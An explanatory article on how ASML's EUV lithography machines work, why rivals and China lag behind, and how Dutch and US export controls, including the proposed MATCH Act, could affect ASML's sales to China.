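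DUV machines get their light from gas lasers and focus it with glass lenses. Neither works for EUV, because no ordinary laser gives enough light at its wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and both glass and air absorb that light.

ASML therefore makes its light from molten tin. A generator shoots droplets of the tin, each about 25 thousandths of a millimetre across, through a chamber at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a much stronger one turns it into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons. The plasma gives off EUV light. ASML's *Light and lasers* puts the rate at 50,000 droplets a second, and the trade fair World of Photonics gives the plasma's temperature as 220,000 degrees Celsius.

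The laser comes from TRUMPF, a family-owned company near Stuttgart. TRUMPF says the laser's amplifier boosts a weak pulse more than 10,000 times in five stages and delivers an average of over 30 kilowatts. heise online's *EUV Lithography* gives the EUV power of ASML's current machines as 600 watts, only about 2% of the laser's power.

ASML develops the rest of the light source in San Diego at Cymer, a business it bought in 2013. Fomenkov, a physicist there, joined in 1992 and has worked on EUV sources since 1997. One of the group's problems is that each exploding droplet scatters tin, which would soon ruin the curved mirror that collects the light. According to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*, a stream of gas turns the stray tin into gaseous compounds and carries them off, so the mirror now lasts well over a year.

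The light travels from the collector through a near-vacuum, from mirror to mirror. Zeiss, in the south German town of Oberkochen, makes each mirror from more than 100 thin layers and polishes it to within less than an atom's thickness. If a mirror were as big as Germany, the highest bump on it would be a millimetre tall, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. Each mirror absorbs around 30% of the light, so a chain of ten would pass on only about 3%. This is why so much of the history of EUV is about the brightness of the light source.

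The mask is a mirror too. During exposure, the mask and the wafer move in opposite directions so that a narrow band of light sweeps across the whole pattern. ASML's *Mechanics and mechatronics* says the mask accelerates at 15 g and the wafer at 5 g, and the two must stay synchronised to the nanometre. The machine holds two wafers at once and measures one while it exposes the other. ASML's standard model processes 220 wafers an hour.

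ASML designs the whole machine and assembles it in Veldhoven, but it relies on 5,100 suppliers. The most important are German, and much of the work is done in the United States. The light source comes from San Diego, and ASML's site in Wilton, Connecticut, works on optics, sensors and precision-motion modules that ASML's *Wilton at a glance* calls "critical" to its lithography machines. These American parts help give Washington legal power over ASML's sales. China also has some influence over supply because the machines contain magnets that need rare earths. ASML has been preparing for Chinese export limits since 2024.

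### Why the wavelength matters

The finest pattern that a machine can print in one exposure follows from a short formula:

smallest half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a pattern of evenly spaced lines. The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k₁ covers everything else, such as the film and the way the light strikes the mask. Engineers can lower k₁, but ASML gives 0.25 as the physical limit. The table uses 0.3, a demanding but realistic value.

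| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Smallest half-pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm |
| Standard EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7 nm |

Immersion DUV machines have the largest numerical aperture of the three because they project light through a film of water, but their longer wavelength outweighs that advantage. ASML says they can print features of 38 nanometres, which means their k₁ is about 0.27 and can hardly be lowered further. High-NA machines, the newest kind of EUV, have larger mirrors. ASML expects chipmakers to start using them for volume production in 2027.

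A fab can still print finer patterns with DUV by exposing the same layer several times, which is called multiple patterning. If the lines have to be twice as close together as the machine can manage, the fab prints every second line, etches those into the wafer, coats it again and prints the remaining lines in the gaps. By the formula, it would take three or four perfectly aligned DUV exposures to match one EUV exposure. In practice, fabs can avoid some exposures by using extra films and etching, though these also add steps. Chinese companies use multiple patterning to make advanced chips without EUV.

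Extra passes take time and spoil chips. Each pass needs its own mask and another turn on the machine, and the new lines must land exactly between the old ones. Even a small error rate builds up. In an invented example with 20 difficult layers, where each pass ruins 1% of the chips on a wafer, about 82% of the chips survive with one pass per layer, but only 55% with three. A fab that can buy EUV machines has good reason to do so, even at a quarter of a billion euros each.

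### Why rivals gave up

Twenty-five years ago ASML had two strong competitors, Nikon and Canon of Japan. Both built experimental EUV tools, but neither ever sold a production version. Developing EUV required years of spending with no sign that it would work.

In 2012, EUV light sources were still too dim for mass production, which required 250 watts. EE Journal (2012) reported that Cymer had reached 50 watts in a source it could put into production that year. Chipmakers needed 100 watts just to expose 60 wafers an hour, and people at that year's main lithography conference were asking whether EUV would ever be bright enough. When ASML and its partners reached 250 watts, Laser Focus World's *The secret of EUV generation* (2017) attributed the success to "careful development of minute details". A rival therefore can't copy the light source by stealing a single trick.

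ASML's customers helped pay for this work. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung together bought 23% of its shares and promised €1.38 billion for its research. A rival would have needed these same companies as customers, and they were now funding ASML. The first chips made with EUV machines reached the market in 2019.

Few investors would pay to create a second supplier of EUV machines. A newcomer today would have to catch up with a company that spends €4.7 billion a year on research. It would also have to find someone to make the mirrors, and Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, which owns almost a quarter of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes them. The market is also small. ASML's *Financial performance* records sales of 48 EUV machines in 2025, four of them High-NA, up from 44 in 2024. Two companies splitting those sales equally would each have had 24 machines over which to spread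 decades of development costs.

The newsletter chippub puts ASML's 2025 revenue from EUV machines at €11.6 billion, or about €240 million per machine. High-NA models cost considerably more and standard ones a little less. ASML sold roughly 300 EUV machines from 2018 to the end of 2025. Almost all of them are presumably still in use, since about 95% of the lithography machines it has sold in the past 30 years are. Service and upgrades for ASML's machines of all types brought in another €8.2 billion in 2025. A rival would lack both this income and the experience ASML's engineers gain from keeping hundreds of EUV machines running in fabs.

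For now, ASML cannot build enough EUV machines. It sold 17 in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of 68 (HardverFokusz.hu, *Rekordot döntött az ASML 2026 harmadik negyedévében*, 2026). Its order book for 2027 and 2028 is practically full. Customers already want to secure machines for 2030 (Shilov, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026). ASML had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028 (Gore-Langton, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, 2026), and it now intends to do more. But it can only grow as fast as its suppliers Zeiss and TRUMPF (heise online, *Lithography systems*). The long wait gives customers a reason to look for substitutes, though none is available yet.

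### Other ways to print a chip

Canon now sells a machine that works more like a stamp. In nanoimprint lithography, a mould presses the pattern into a liquid film on the wafer, and ultraviolet light hardens it. The machine doesn't need a powerful light source or Zeiss mirrors, and Canon says it can print lines 14 nanometres wide. But the mould touches the wafer, so a speck of dirt can damage the mould and then spoil chip after chip. Aligning one layer with the next is also hard. Canon put the machine on sale in 2023 and delivered one to a research consortium in Texas the following year, but it is still far from being used on TSMC's production lines.

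Electron beams can draw even finer patterns and need no mask. But they are slow, because a beam draws the pattern point by point, whereas light prints it all in one sweep. ASML's inspection machines, which use electron beams to look for defects, have the same problem. The newest model has 25 beams and works ten times as fast as a machine with one. The Dutch company Mapper tried to print chips with thousands of beams at once, but it went bankrupt in 2018 and ASML bought its patents. Electron beams remain useful for making masks and small batches of special chips.

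The American start-up Substrate wants to print chips with X-rays, which have a shorter wavelength than EUV light, and to produce them with a particle accelerator. It revealed its work in October 2025, with $100 million from investors and pictures of very fine test patterns. Substrate plans to run its own fabs, so it would compete with TSMC as well as ASML. It has to solve the problems that both companies face, and printing good test patterns is easier than the rest of that work.

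Some inventors want to replace only the light source. Another American start-up, xLight, is working on an accelerator that would feed light into EUV machines like ASML's. If xLight succeeded, ASML would keep its monopoly on the machine but depend more on American technology. A Russian proposal would use xenon gas instead of tin, at a wavelength of 11.2 nanometres. According to a post on the chip-industry forum SemiWiki, the planned source would produce about 5 watts, enough for a demonstration machine but too little for mass production.

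### How far China has come

China has the strongest motive to copy ASML because it cannot buy EUV machines. Its government will also fund work that no private investor would. News reports of Chinese breakthroughs often conflate producing EUV light, printing a test wafer and running a fab, which can be achieved many years apart.

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that the prototype generates EUV light but has made no working chips. It fills nearly a whole factory floor. Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, built it with parts from old ASML machines and restricted components from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take lithography machines apart and put them back together.

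Reuters did not report how bright that light is. Another Chinese source, which the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented in October 2026, produces just over 15 watts, and 90% of its parts are made in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. Its power is a fortieth of that of ASML's current sources and less than a third of what Cymer's source produced in 2012. Langdao Silex hopes to have a commercial product in three to five years. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, names power and long-term stability as the main obstacles.

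Printing a test wafer requires the optics, the mask and the moving stages to work together, and the optics are China's weak point. The Shenzhen team has struggled to get mirrors comparable to Zeiss's. A research institute in Changchun brought EUV light into the prototype's optical system, but the optics still need a lot of refinement. Beijing wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 is more realistic.

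Even a working chip would prove little about commercial production. The EUV demonstration machines that ASML delivered to research centres in Belgium and New York State in 2006 printed test wafers 13 years before the first commercial chips made with EUV. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) cites Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul. He says one could truthfully announce that the Korean company Esol had developed an EUV source and printed a pattern with it, but that this would mean little for commercial production.

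A fab needs a machine that prints thousands of wafers accurately, quickly and without breaking down. A machine with a 15-watt light source would be far too slow, even if everything else in it were as good as ASML's. Engineers estimated in 2012 that 100 watts were enough for 60 wafers an hour, and at that ratio 15 watts are enough for nine. Running day and night all year, the machine would make about 79,000 exposures. A chip with 20 EUV layers needs 20 exposures per wafer, so the year's output would be fewer than 4,000 finished wafers. No commercial chipmaker would accept that. A government that badly wanted a small supply of advanced chips might, and it could build more machines. So China could have a few EUV chips of its own well before it has a machine that anyone else would buy.

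### China's DUV machines may matter sooner

China is closer to replacing ASML's older machines. In July 2026, *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* reported, citing one source, that state-owned Aishengna had begun producing immersion DUV machines in Shanghai. The plan is for about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with deliveries to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and others. ASML's shares fell 8% when the news first came out.

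ASML still makes far more DUV machines than China does. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares China's five machines a year with ASML's 130, presumably counting only immersion models, since ASML sold 279 DUV machines of all kinds in 2025. The Chinese machines also need more testing. JP Morgan analysts warned that producing a handful of machines does not prove they are fit for high-volume manufacturing. Ahn remembers an earlier Chinese announcement of a DUV machine but has not heard of it being used in mass production.

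The best Chinese machine may rely heavily on foreign parts. SMIC is testing one with projection lenses from Zeiss, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). Since Zeiss says it supplies only ASML, the lenses may well have come out of second-hand ASML machines. Lenses from that source are good enough for a few prototypes but a poor basis for making 20 machines a year, unless Chinese optics improve quickly.

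The same investigation found that Huawei is paying Chinese lithography suppliers and getting their equipment into fabs, where engineers can find out what goes wrong. This could prove more important than any one machine. ASML improved its machines in much the same way, with customers who put up with early models and helped to fix them. Until recently Chinese toolmakers lacked such customers because fabs preferred to buy from ASML, but export controls have made that harder.

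If China built working DUV machines, it could use them with multiple patterning to keep making fairly advanced chips even if ASML had to stop deliveries or repairs. ASML would then lose sales in a market that brought in about 16% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, but it would keep its monopoly on EUV.

Estimates of how long the monopoly will last differ partly because they refer to different achievements. The insiders who gave Reuters a date of 2030 meant working chips from a prototype, while the experts Jo consulted doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade, so both could be right. Cymer and ASML took seven years to get from 50 watts to commercial chips, and Langdao Silex has not yet reached 50 watts. But the Chinese engineers know that tin droplets work, and some of them helped to build ASML's machines. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer now at the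 research firm SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that Chinese success is "just a question of timeline".

ASML's machines will also have improved by then. The company expects to have 1,000-watt sources ready for mass production by 2030, in machines that expose 330 wafers an hour. It would be surprising if a Chinese fab made EUV chips in useful numbers before the mid-2030s, though the Shenzhen prototype also surprised most analysts. ASML's monopoly should last longer outside China, because to switch, TSMC, Samsung and Intel would have to trust their most valuable production lines to a Chinese machine with no track record in a commercial fab.

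## Who decides where ASML may sell

ASML needs permission from the Dutch government to send an EUV machine, or one of its better DUV machines, outside the European Union. Under American law, it may also need permission from the US government, even for a machine shipped directly from the Netherlands to China. For years the two governments settled their differences in private talks, and the Dutch usually made some concessions under American pressure. The MATCH Act, which Congress may pass before the end of 2026, would give the Dutch a deadline to adopt American limits and would require the US government to act if they refuse.

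### The Dutch licence

An EU regulation lists goods with both civilian and military uses that need a licence to leave the EU, including EUV machines. But member states grant or refuse the licences, so the Dutch government decides on ASML's. It can judge each order separately, based on the machine model, the customer and what the customer is likely to make.

The EU list largely follows that of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate their export controls. Russia is a member and can block changes, so governments that want to control something new increasingly do it alone. EU law allows this, and in 2023 the Netherlands imposed its own controls on ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines.

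Dutch ministers wanted to keep decisions about ASML's exports to themselves. In late 2022 Liesje Schreinemacher, then the trade minister, told parliament that if the matter went into an "EU basket", the EU might trade away DUV machines in a deal with Washington, the South China Morning Post reported. But keeping the decision national also leaves a small country to face American pressure on its own.

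### When American law applies to a Dutch machine

American export controls apply to products as well as companies. A machine that a Dutch company builds in the Netherlands can come under them in two ways.

The first is the de minimis rule, from the legal term for something too small to matter. A foreign product comes under American export controls if American parts make up more than a certain share of its value, normally 25%. That share includes only parts that would themselves need an American licence for the same destination.

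In an invented example, ASML sells an immersion DUV machine to a Chinese fab for €80 million, of which €12 million, or 15%, is the value of controlled American parts. Under a 25% threshold, the rule doesn't cover the machine, and ASML needs only a Dutch licence. Under a 0% threshold, ASML needs an American licence too, and would still need one if the only controlled American part were a sensor worth €20,000.

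The second is the foreign direct product rule, which can apply even to a machine with no American parts. It covers foreign goods made directly with American technology or software, or made in a plant whose main equipment derives from them. The US government used it in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. TSMC complied because it could not run its fabs without American tools.

The US government can enforce its claim of jurisdiction over ASML's sales because ASML's light sources come from San Diego and the company has thousands of employees in the United States.

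### From EUV to DUV

In 2019 the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). No Chinese fab has received an EUV machine since. Washington stopped the sale through a Dutch licensing decision, without having to apply American law to ASML.

Chinese chipmakers bought DUV machines instead. In October 2022 the United States restricted its toolmakers' sales to advanced Chinese fabs and asked the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. The Dutch reached an understanding with Washington in January 2023, but the details became public only in March, when Schreinemacher wrote to parliament, as TechYes reported. The Dutch licence requirement for newer immersion machines took effect that September.

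The first Dutch control list left out two older immersion models, the 1970i and the 1980i. A month later the United States lowered its de minimis threshold to zero for such machines if they were going to advanced Chinese fabs, so any American content brought them under its export rules. For almost a year ASML needed an American licence for machines that the Dutch government was willing to let it export. In September 2024 the Dutch government adopted the American restriction by adding both models to its own list, and the United States left the licensing to the Dutch.

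American officials also wanted ASML to stop repairing some of the machines it had already sold. Fortune (2024) reported in April that they were pressing the Dutch government on this and had asked Japan for tighter controls. ASML still services machines in China.

In December 2024 the Biden administration restricted 140 more companies, among them leading Chinese chip firms, and issued a new direct product rule for chipmaking tools. The rule exempted the Netherlands, Japan and other countries whose own controls Washington considered good enough. ASML left its forecasts unchanged, according to Fortune's *Dutch chip giant ASML forecasts Trump tariffs won’t have a ‘material impact’* (2024). The exemption protected Dutch control over ASML's exports, but Washington could withdraw the exemption.

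### What the MATCH Act would do

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) is the bill as Representative Michael Baumgartner and ten colleagues from both parties introduced it on 2 April. It lays down a timetable:

1. Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, American officials list the chipmaking equipment that China cannot produce in volume at comparable quality, and the Chinese fabs that they want to cut off. All immersion DUV machines go on the equipment list automatically, however old or imprecise.
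2. In the meantime, diplomats ask the allies that make such equipment to stop selling it anywhere in China, and to stop supplying or servicing the listed fabs.
3. By day 150, officials certify that every one of these allies has complied, or they give Congress the names of those that have not.
4. For companies in the countries they name, the United States then imposes the controls itself.

The fourth step relies on very broad definitions. The bill sets the de minimis threshold at zero and also covers any foreign machine containing chips presumably designed or made with American technology. Nearly all chipmakers use American tools or design software, and a lithography machine contains many ordinary chips, so ASML could hardly build a modern machine that fell outside the definition.

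If that were not enough, officials could restrict what foreign companies do with "essential components" that already come under American law. ASML's light sources are an obvious candidate. This clause doesn't depend on anyone in Europe accepting that American law applies to Dutch machines, because Washington could control the parts before they left California.

Servicing includes repairs, spare-part installation, calibration, software updates, training and advice by phone. ASML would need a licence to do any of this at the listed fabs, and under the original text officials would refuse licences as a matter of policy.

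Two provisions would limit the damage to ASML. The bill exempts fabs that are already in China when it becomes law if their owners are headquartered elsewhere, so ASML could go on supplying the Chinese plants of Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC. The law would also expire after five years.

Later in April, Baumgartner offered a less strict version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). The table shows the main changes.

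| Provision | As introduced | April amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Time to list equipment and fabs | 60 days | 90 days |
| Time for allies to match | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible one-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Applications to sell | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Foreign-owned fabs in China | Exempt if they already exist | The same |
| Expiry | After five years | The same |

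A presumption of denial leaves officials some room to approve an unusual case. The amendment is less clear about servicing. One clause requires only a licence, while another requires officials to judge servicing applications by the same standard as sales.

Under the amendment, an ally would also gain little freedom by complying. Washington could lift its controls once the Dutch had matched them. But if American officials later concluded that the Netherlands had weakened its controls, "including through licensing administration policies or practices", they would have to reimpose the American ones within 60 days. The Dutch would still issue the licences, but American officials would check whether they issued too many. The Dutch government could no longer judge each order on its merits if its judgement differed much from Washington's.

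ASML's chief executive would get a letter explaining the new rules and the penalties for breaking them, which include prison under the 2018 American law that the amendment cites. A commercial clause also bars officials from using the extension in a way that would harm American companies' technological lead over their allied competitors.

### How a chip-smuggling scandal revived the bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, but for months it looked unlikely to become law. In June the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and took the unusual step of lobbying members of Congress in person, according to The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs* (2026). By July the Senate's draft changes to the annual defence bill included the MATCH Act and two related bills on AI chips. An article republished by Senator Banks's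 office (2026) described significant opposition in the technology industry to all three. Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed them too.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought Nvidia chips in large numbers, and American investigators suspected that some of them had gone to China illegally. The affair reached Jensen Huang in November 2026, when reports linked him to a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of spying for China, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. Huang had led Nvidia for more than three decades and has since left as chief executive.

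The scandal did not involve lithography machines, but it helped the MATCH Act because Huang had been the most influential opponent of tight controls on China. By Reiners's account, he had persuaded President Trump, almost single-handedly, to go easy on enforcing the older limits on Nvidia's chips. Huang's reduced influence and new revelations about smuggling through Singapore gave supporters of tighter controls their chance. The Commerce Department acted first, with a November rule against Chinese companies' use of AI chips in data centres abroad. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

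Members of Congress like to attach other legislation to the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets out American military programmes and spending, because it has passed every year since the early 1960s. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes the MATCH Act alongside purchases of fighter aircraft and destroyers and a Fix Our Forests Act. A member who objects only to the MATCH Act has to decide whether opposing it is worth voting against the rest of the bill.

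Until the last moment, it was unclear whether the package would include the MATCH Act. On the morning of 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, had called the bill too broad and said it might have to wait until 2027. That same day the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) and its House counterpart released their texts, and both included the act. *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two drafts have identical export-control wording. It comes from the MATCH Act and from the AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts, which concern sales of AI chips. The deadline for allies is back to 150 days, servicing at Chinese fabs will need a licence, and the exemption for foreign-owned fabs and the five-year expiry remain.

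Sjoerdsma flew to Washington on 9 December for two days of talks. Congress had not voted by that evening, but a vote was possible within the week. If the president signed the bill on 20 December, the allies' deadline would fall on 19 May 2027.

Reiners expects that the White House would still have discretion over how aggressively to apply the law, and Trump may not want to spoil his relations with Xi Jinping. This might spare ASML for a while, but the company would then depend on the president's mood, and later on his successor's.

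### What ASML could lose

China accounted for 33% of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, or about €10.8 billion. ASML expects that share to fall to around 20% in 2026. The share is falling partly because sales elsewhere have grown so fast, and ASML is therefore less exposed to China than it was a year ago.

Estimates of the damage vary with what people count:

| Who made or reported the estimate | What would stop | Possible loss |
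|---|---|---|
| Figures usually cited, according to IO+ | Servicing in China | $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year |
| Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief | A full servicing ban, according to IO+ | 14–15% of revenue, 16–17% of operating income |
| Analysts at Bernstein | All immersion lithography in China | 16% of revenue |
| Critics of the bill, according to IO+ | All sales in China | Up to $9 billion |

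IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports Dassen's figure and ties it to servicing alone. That is hard to believe, because 15% of ASML's 2025 revenue is €4.9 billion, several times the usual estimate for servicing in China. He was more likely including lost sales of new machines, in which case his figure is close to Bernstein's, reported in trend's *ASML besorgt über Verschärfung der US-Exportkontrollen* (2026). About 15% of revenue therefore seems the best estimate for a strict version of the law. The $9 billion figure is too high, since foreign-owned fabs are exempt and ASML could probably still sell some older machines that don't use immersion.

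ASML would survive such a loss, particularly because customers wait years for its EUV machines. Investors seem to agree. The shares fell a little over 3% on 9 December, compared with 8% in July on news that China was making its own immersion machines. The comparison is only suggestive, because the share price may already have reflected some of the risk. ASML said the effect would depend heavily on how governments coordinated and implemented the law.

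### The security case, and whether a ban would work

The bill's supporters start from the military value of AI. The Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026) argues that computing power is critical to advanced AI and that the United States and its allies are ahead of China because they have better chips. It describes the loophole as allies buying American technology and reselling it to China. That describes ASML poorly, because the company sells its own machines, which contain some American technology, but there is a gap between American and Dutch controls.

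Chinese fabs used that gap to buy more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and over 300 are now thought to be running in China. With multiple patterning, these machines can make Huawei's Ascend AI chips. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group quoted by IO+, therefore calls DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain". Its endorsement, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), describes the bill as a way to make allies close the gap.

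Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says that China cannot make advanced chips without these tools and probably won't be able to for years (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026)). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, made another argument, meant for the Dutch, when he told the newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. In April he urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to raise the matter with the Dutch government, after reports that ASML planned to ship certain advanced lithography systems to China by the end of the year (House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026)).

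A ban on new sales may come late. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+. If so, they would not run short until about 2030, and the law would expire at the end of 2031. The bill would require officials to explain what they have done to prevent stockpiling before granting allies more time.

Ending servicing would have an effect much sooner. IO+ says that without ASML's maintenance, the share of usable chips from Chinese fabs would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. It gives no source for the estimate, but lithography machines need constant attention, and Chinese technicians would have to find parts and software for over 300 machines. On the December timetable, the decline might become noticeable in the second half of 2028.

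After that the effects are harder to predict. Critics expect Chinese engineers to dismantle, modify and copy the machines they have. Dassen and Fouquet both warn that restrictions speed up Chinese rivals. They have an obvious commercial reason to say so, but a fab that cannot get its ASML machines repaired would have more reason to try local ones. Moolenaar could answer that China will build its own machines anyway, and that a delay of a few years is worthwhile while AI is advancing this quickly. The disagreement is largely about how much those years matter. The Netherlands and the United States may reasonably judge this differently, because Dutch companies would bear most of the cost.

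The bill would also burden other toolmakers. CSIS lists Nikon and Canon among the bill's main targets, and Tokyo Electron, which makes other kinds of chipmaking equipment, is also exposed.

### The Dutch objection

The Dutch government objects mainly to Washington making the decision. Sjoerdsma told parliament the bill goes "way too far". A foreign ministry spokesperson said each country should set its own export rules and called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". The Netherlands wants to keep judging licences case by case and argues that export controls work best when countries cooperate voluntarily.

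He also complains of a double standard, because American companies may still sell some AI chips to China. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes him as saying, "That doesn't add up." Nvidia, for instance, received permission to sell advanced chips in China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. A restriction is harder to justify on security grounds when an American company can pay for an exception. The complaint will be weaker if Congress passes the whole package, because the AI Overwatch Act would require officials to refuse licences for the most powerful chips.

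The Netherlands blocked EUV sales in 2019 and restricted DUV sales in 2023 and 2024, each time after American pressure. The Dutch government still made those decisions and could negotiate which machines to include and when. The MATCH Act would leave it much less room to negotiate, because allies would have to match the practical effect of American controls by a fixed date.

The Dutch government once wanted to keep DUV machines out of an "EU basket", but it now needs the EU's help to respond to the bill. Sjoerdsma has a three-stage plan. He is first trying to stop the bill, together with the European Commission, Germany and France. If it passes, he will ask Washington not to enforce it. Finally, the Netherlands would work with the EU to limit the damage and consider countermeasures.

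Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, says allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation and not impose them on one another. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, warned at a technology meeting in Paris that the law could considerably damage any European company and would also hurt the American economy.

But neither Sjoerdsma nor the Commission has said what the countermeasures would be. The EU has a blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions, but it would help ASML very little. After the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU used the statute to protect European trade there, and large European companies left Iran anyway to keep their access to the American market. ASML would be in a weaker position than most of them because it cannot finish an EUV machine without American parts. A request for lenient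 enforcement seems more promising, at least under a president who has been reluctant to enforce such controls himself.

### How China might retaliate

China's Ministry of Commerce warned in April that it would take "necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies if the MATCH Act became law. Beijing has since adopted decrees under which foreign companies could face heavy penalties for breaking contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML has contracts to service machines in China, so if Washington forbade that work, the company would risk a Chinese penalty for stopping or an American one for continuing.

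The Chinese government could also retaliate against the Netherlands or all of Europe, and two events in 2025 suggest how. In the first, China restricted rare-earth exports in response to American trade measures. European companies also needed Chinese licences, though they had done nothing to provoke the restrictions, and some car-part makers had to stop production lines. Reiners thinks Beijing would not hesitate to make an example of the Netherlands to discourage other countries from following Washington. China could also hurt ASML directly by restricting exports of the rare-earth magnets used in its machines.

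The Nexperia dispute is a closer parallel, because Beijing blocked exports in response to a Dutch decision and the Dutch government gave way. Wingtech, Nexperia's Chinese owner, is suing the company and three of its executives under China's law against foreign sanctions. It wants full control restored and 8 billion yuan (nearly $1.2 billion) in compensation, according to World Trade Scanner's *Dutch Trade Minister to Visit China Amid ASML Export Curbs* (2026). The suit is an early indication of what ASML might face if a Chinese fab sued it over cancelled repairs.

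The Dutch government has tried to keep relations with Beijing calm. Sjoerdsma, whom China sanctioned in 2021 when he was a member of parliament, was due to lead a trade delegation there in July 2026. In November the two countries' foreign ministers issued a joint declaration reaffirming their dialogue on export controls.

China's response could depend on which government formally imposes the ban. If the Netherlands adopts matching controls within 150 days, it keeps its licensing powers, but China can then treat the ban as a Dutch act and respond as it did over Nexperia. If the Netherlands refuses and the United States imposes the controls itself, the Dutch can say they resisted, and China would have less reason to punish them. But China's rare-earth controls show that Europe can suffer even when China's dispute is with the United States.

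China also has something to lose, because its fabs need ASML's engineers. That is a good reason for restraint while repairs continue, and probably explains some of the friendly language in November. A complete servicing ban would remove that reason, so some form of retaliation looks likely if Washington enforces the law strictly, and much less likely if the White House grants licences for repairs. The most dangerous outcome for the Netherlands would be a Dutch ban that covers servicing, because Beijing would then have a clear target and little left to lose.

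## Could Europe use ASML as leverage?

So far the United States has gained more politically from ASML's monopoly than Europe has, by using it to keep advanced lithography out of China. People who want Europe to become indispensable hope Europe can use the monopoly too, for example to secure a supply of AI chips or deter Washington from restricting them.

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) sets out the theory behind this hope. It argues that global networks make countries depend on one another unequally, because companies tend to build them around a few efficient hubs. A state with authority over a hub can use it against everyone who needs it. One example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages for some 11,000 financial institutions. The United States and its allies can make SWIFT hand over information about payments, which Farrell and Newman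 call the panopticon effect, or cut off a country's banks, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

ASML offers some of both effects. In summer 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company's executives that one of its EUV machines might have reached China. According to Casteels, ASML denied it and said it could account for every installed machine through remote telemetry. So the company has unusually good information about where the world's advanced chipmaking machines are.

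A state can exploit a hub only if it has legal or physical authority over it and others can't easily bypass it. The state also needs laws and agencies that let it use that authority. Farrell and Newman found, for instance, that Washington could collect information from American internet companies but had no legal means to make them cut other countries off. Where several states share control of a hub, they may have to act together.

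### Who has authority over ASML

ASML's EUV machines are about as hard to do without as any product in the world. Its immersion DUV machines give Europe less leverage, because Nikon sells them too.

Having the authority to use ASML as leverage is the harder condition for Europe to meet. The Dutch and American governments can each block a shipment of EUV machines, so neither can guarantee that one goes ahead. Washington's influence goes back to the origins of the technology. ASML joined an American research consortium's EUV work in 1999 and makes the machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, according to *Challenges to Chokepoints*.

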